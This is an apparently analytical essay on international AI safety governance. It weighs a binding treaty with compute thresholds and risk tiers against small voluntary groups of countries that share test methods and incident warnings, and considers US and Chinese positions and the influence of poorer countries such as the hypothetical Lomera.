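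The network's members mainly develop methods together. They run the same tests on the same models, as they did when testing safeguards in different languages, and compare the results to find faults in the method. The network then publishes guidance that anybody can use.

The international network of AI safety institutes doesn't certify models and has no power to delay their release. A country that joins gains colleagues and methods at first, but membership doesn't give it access to unreleased models. The British and American institutes get that access through their own agreements with developers, and they can't simply pass on what they learn.

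The Paris declaration expands the network's role to include making test methods and results comparable and available to countries in different regions. Kenya is the network's only member from the developing world, so the network would have to either admit more countries or work for non-members. An institute like Lomera's would struggle to be a full member, but it could more easily be an associate that contributes one set of test cases a year and receives everyone's results.

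### The case for a treaty

Voluntary groups can't bind a government that refuses to join, or a developer whose government ignores violations. Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons why researchers want an international agreement. First, the harm can cross borders. Second, the supply chain for AI chips is spread over several countries, so checking compliance requires their cooperation. Third, countries that compete without an agreement may neglect safety to stay ahead.

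One proposed treaty would set a threshold of computing power above which developers would have to pass audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, similar to today's, would become a regulator that oversees the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, prefer to agree on principles first and add detailed protocols later. Their first protocol would sort AI into four levels:

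| Risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Low | No international regulation |
| Higher | Licences based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run it |
| Extreme | Nobody may develop it until there are sufficient safety measures |

A council would make the political decisions, with a scientific commission to advise it, an agency to monitor compliance and a procedure for settling disputes. A core group of countries could start, but the rules should eventually apply to all countries.

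The treaties on the ozone layer took this route successfully. The 1985 convention contained almost no firm obligations. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited ozone-destroying chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that didn't join. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, a fund that has since approved more than 4 billion dollars for them. Every country eventually joined.

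Countries protecting the ozone layer had an advantage that those regulating AI lack, because scientists could identify the chemicals that did the damage and measure how much was in the air. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, since it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers. But the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better methods also let developers get the same ability from less computing power, so a threshold goes out of date. One proposal would have members review the threshold at least once a year, while two researchers on the subject think a review every couple of months may be necessary, a pace few treaties have ever matched.

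A treaty also needs a test that distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, but there is none that everyone accepts. If the treaty requires "rigorous evaluation" without defining it, each government will decide for itself whether it complies, and years of negotiation would have produced something close to the Paris declaration.

### The case for small voluntary groups

Wong's approach avoids most of these problems. Five countries can start exchanging incident reports next month and change their categories if those don't work. They don't need the consent of a government that dislikes the idea. If the pilot fails, they lose some staff time, and other groups can learn from the failure.

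Small groups also find it easier to keep secrets. A useful report on a hacking test has to include the weakness the model exploited, which could also help criminals, and developers worry about competitors seeing their reports. The more countries that receive a report, the more likely it is to leak, and the more its writer will leave out. One compromise, based on WHO's confidential reports, is to give the full findings only to regulators that have signed a promise of secrecy. Everyone else could get a page with the model version, a general description of the danger and instructions on what to switch off, which is mostly what Lomera needs.

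A small group of cooperating countries can exclude others. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that at their summit in June, the G7 countries discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. A country left out of such a scheme may lose both the models and their safety information, and its hospitals will use whatever models they can download. Warnings about a model's faults should therefore go to everyone who uses it, including users in countries that would not qualify as trusted partners.

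### Washington and Beijing

The United States tends to prefer cooperation it can leave. It belongs to the International Network, but in September 2025 its delegate told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. It also joined talks in Paris without signing, which fits that position.

China officially favours governing AI through the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a programme led jointly by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, calls for a UN-centred system and argues that export controls leave less room for cooperation. It also presents China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026), China invited Singapore to take part, but South-East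 Asian countries have no common position on the organisation or on Pax Silica, an AI coalition led by the United States. Smaller countries may end up choosing between two sets of standards for reasons that have little to do with safety.

International safety work can begin without both China and the United States. In aviation, the Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970, more than two decades after the organisation began. Testers don't need China's permission to examine the models that Chinese developers publish for download. But they can examine them only after release, when nobody can recall the copies, and they learn nothing about accidents inside the developers' laboratories. Small groups can therefore do a lot of useful testing without China and the United States, but they can't slow a race between the two.

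### Who writes the standards

Lomera has one vote in the UN General Assembly, the same as China, but none in a club of rich countries. For a poor country, this is the best argument for a UN institution. The General Assembly has already set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and poorer countries could use both to get their concerns into a treaty.

A vote doesn't guarantee influence. Specialists write technical standards in working groups that meet for weeks, and a government with two engineers can't send one of them each time. By the time diplomats vote, specialists from other countries have decided what counts as a serious incident and which languages the tests cover. A standard may pass unanimously and still be useless in Lomera because those specialists assumed every hospital has a security team.

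Whoever runs the process could pay for delegates from poorer countries and let them take part by video. It would be better to require that two countries with small staffs try each standard before it is adopted. Lomera's nurse and one engineer could try out an incident form in a week, and would learn more about it than a delegate who only reads it.

### Evidence that should change minds

For now, there is a stronger case for small groups of countries to handle testing and incident warnings, because the methods are still changing and most of the benefit doesn't require every country to join. Small groups can do almost nothing to stop a dangerous development that the developer's own government tolerates, and only an agreement that includes the United States and China could help with that. Governments can pursue both approaches, but few have enough diplomats and engineers to give them equal attention,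 so they should say in advance what would make them shift their attention from one to the other.

Several developments would strengthen the case for a treaty:

- A host government knows about a dangerous fault in a developer's model and doesn't warn the countries that use it.
- Developers move large training runs to countries outside every voluntary group.
- Independent institutes repeatedly test the same models without seeing each other's results and reach the same conclusions. A treaty could then use those tests as a trigger.
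- Washington and Beijing agree on something narrow that each can check, such as counting the chips in large data centres.

A single convincing experiment could also matter. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to design tests that would persuade any policymaker that a model was dangerous enough to justify a pause. One example is a randomised trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The trial would have to stop well short of a real weapon.

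Small groups should have to show results within a year or two. If Singapore's pilot starts, its members could count the warnings that led an office in another country to change something before anyone got hurt. Even a few such cases would matter more than a long list of signatories. If the members exchange only what newspapers have already printed, or if all the reports come from developers, the pilot will have failed to serve the purpose Wong gave it. The Paris signatories promised a public repository, and anyone can check next November whether it exists and whether its results are comparable.

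A sceptic could also measure poorer countries' influence by counting the test cases they contributed, the people from those countries who helped write the standards, and the objections from countries like Lomera that changed the text. If these counts are still close to zero after two years of voluntary cooperation, poorer countries would have good reason to assign their few diplomats to the UN instead.
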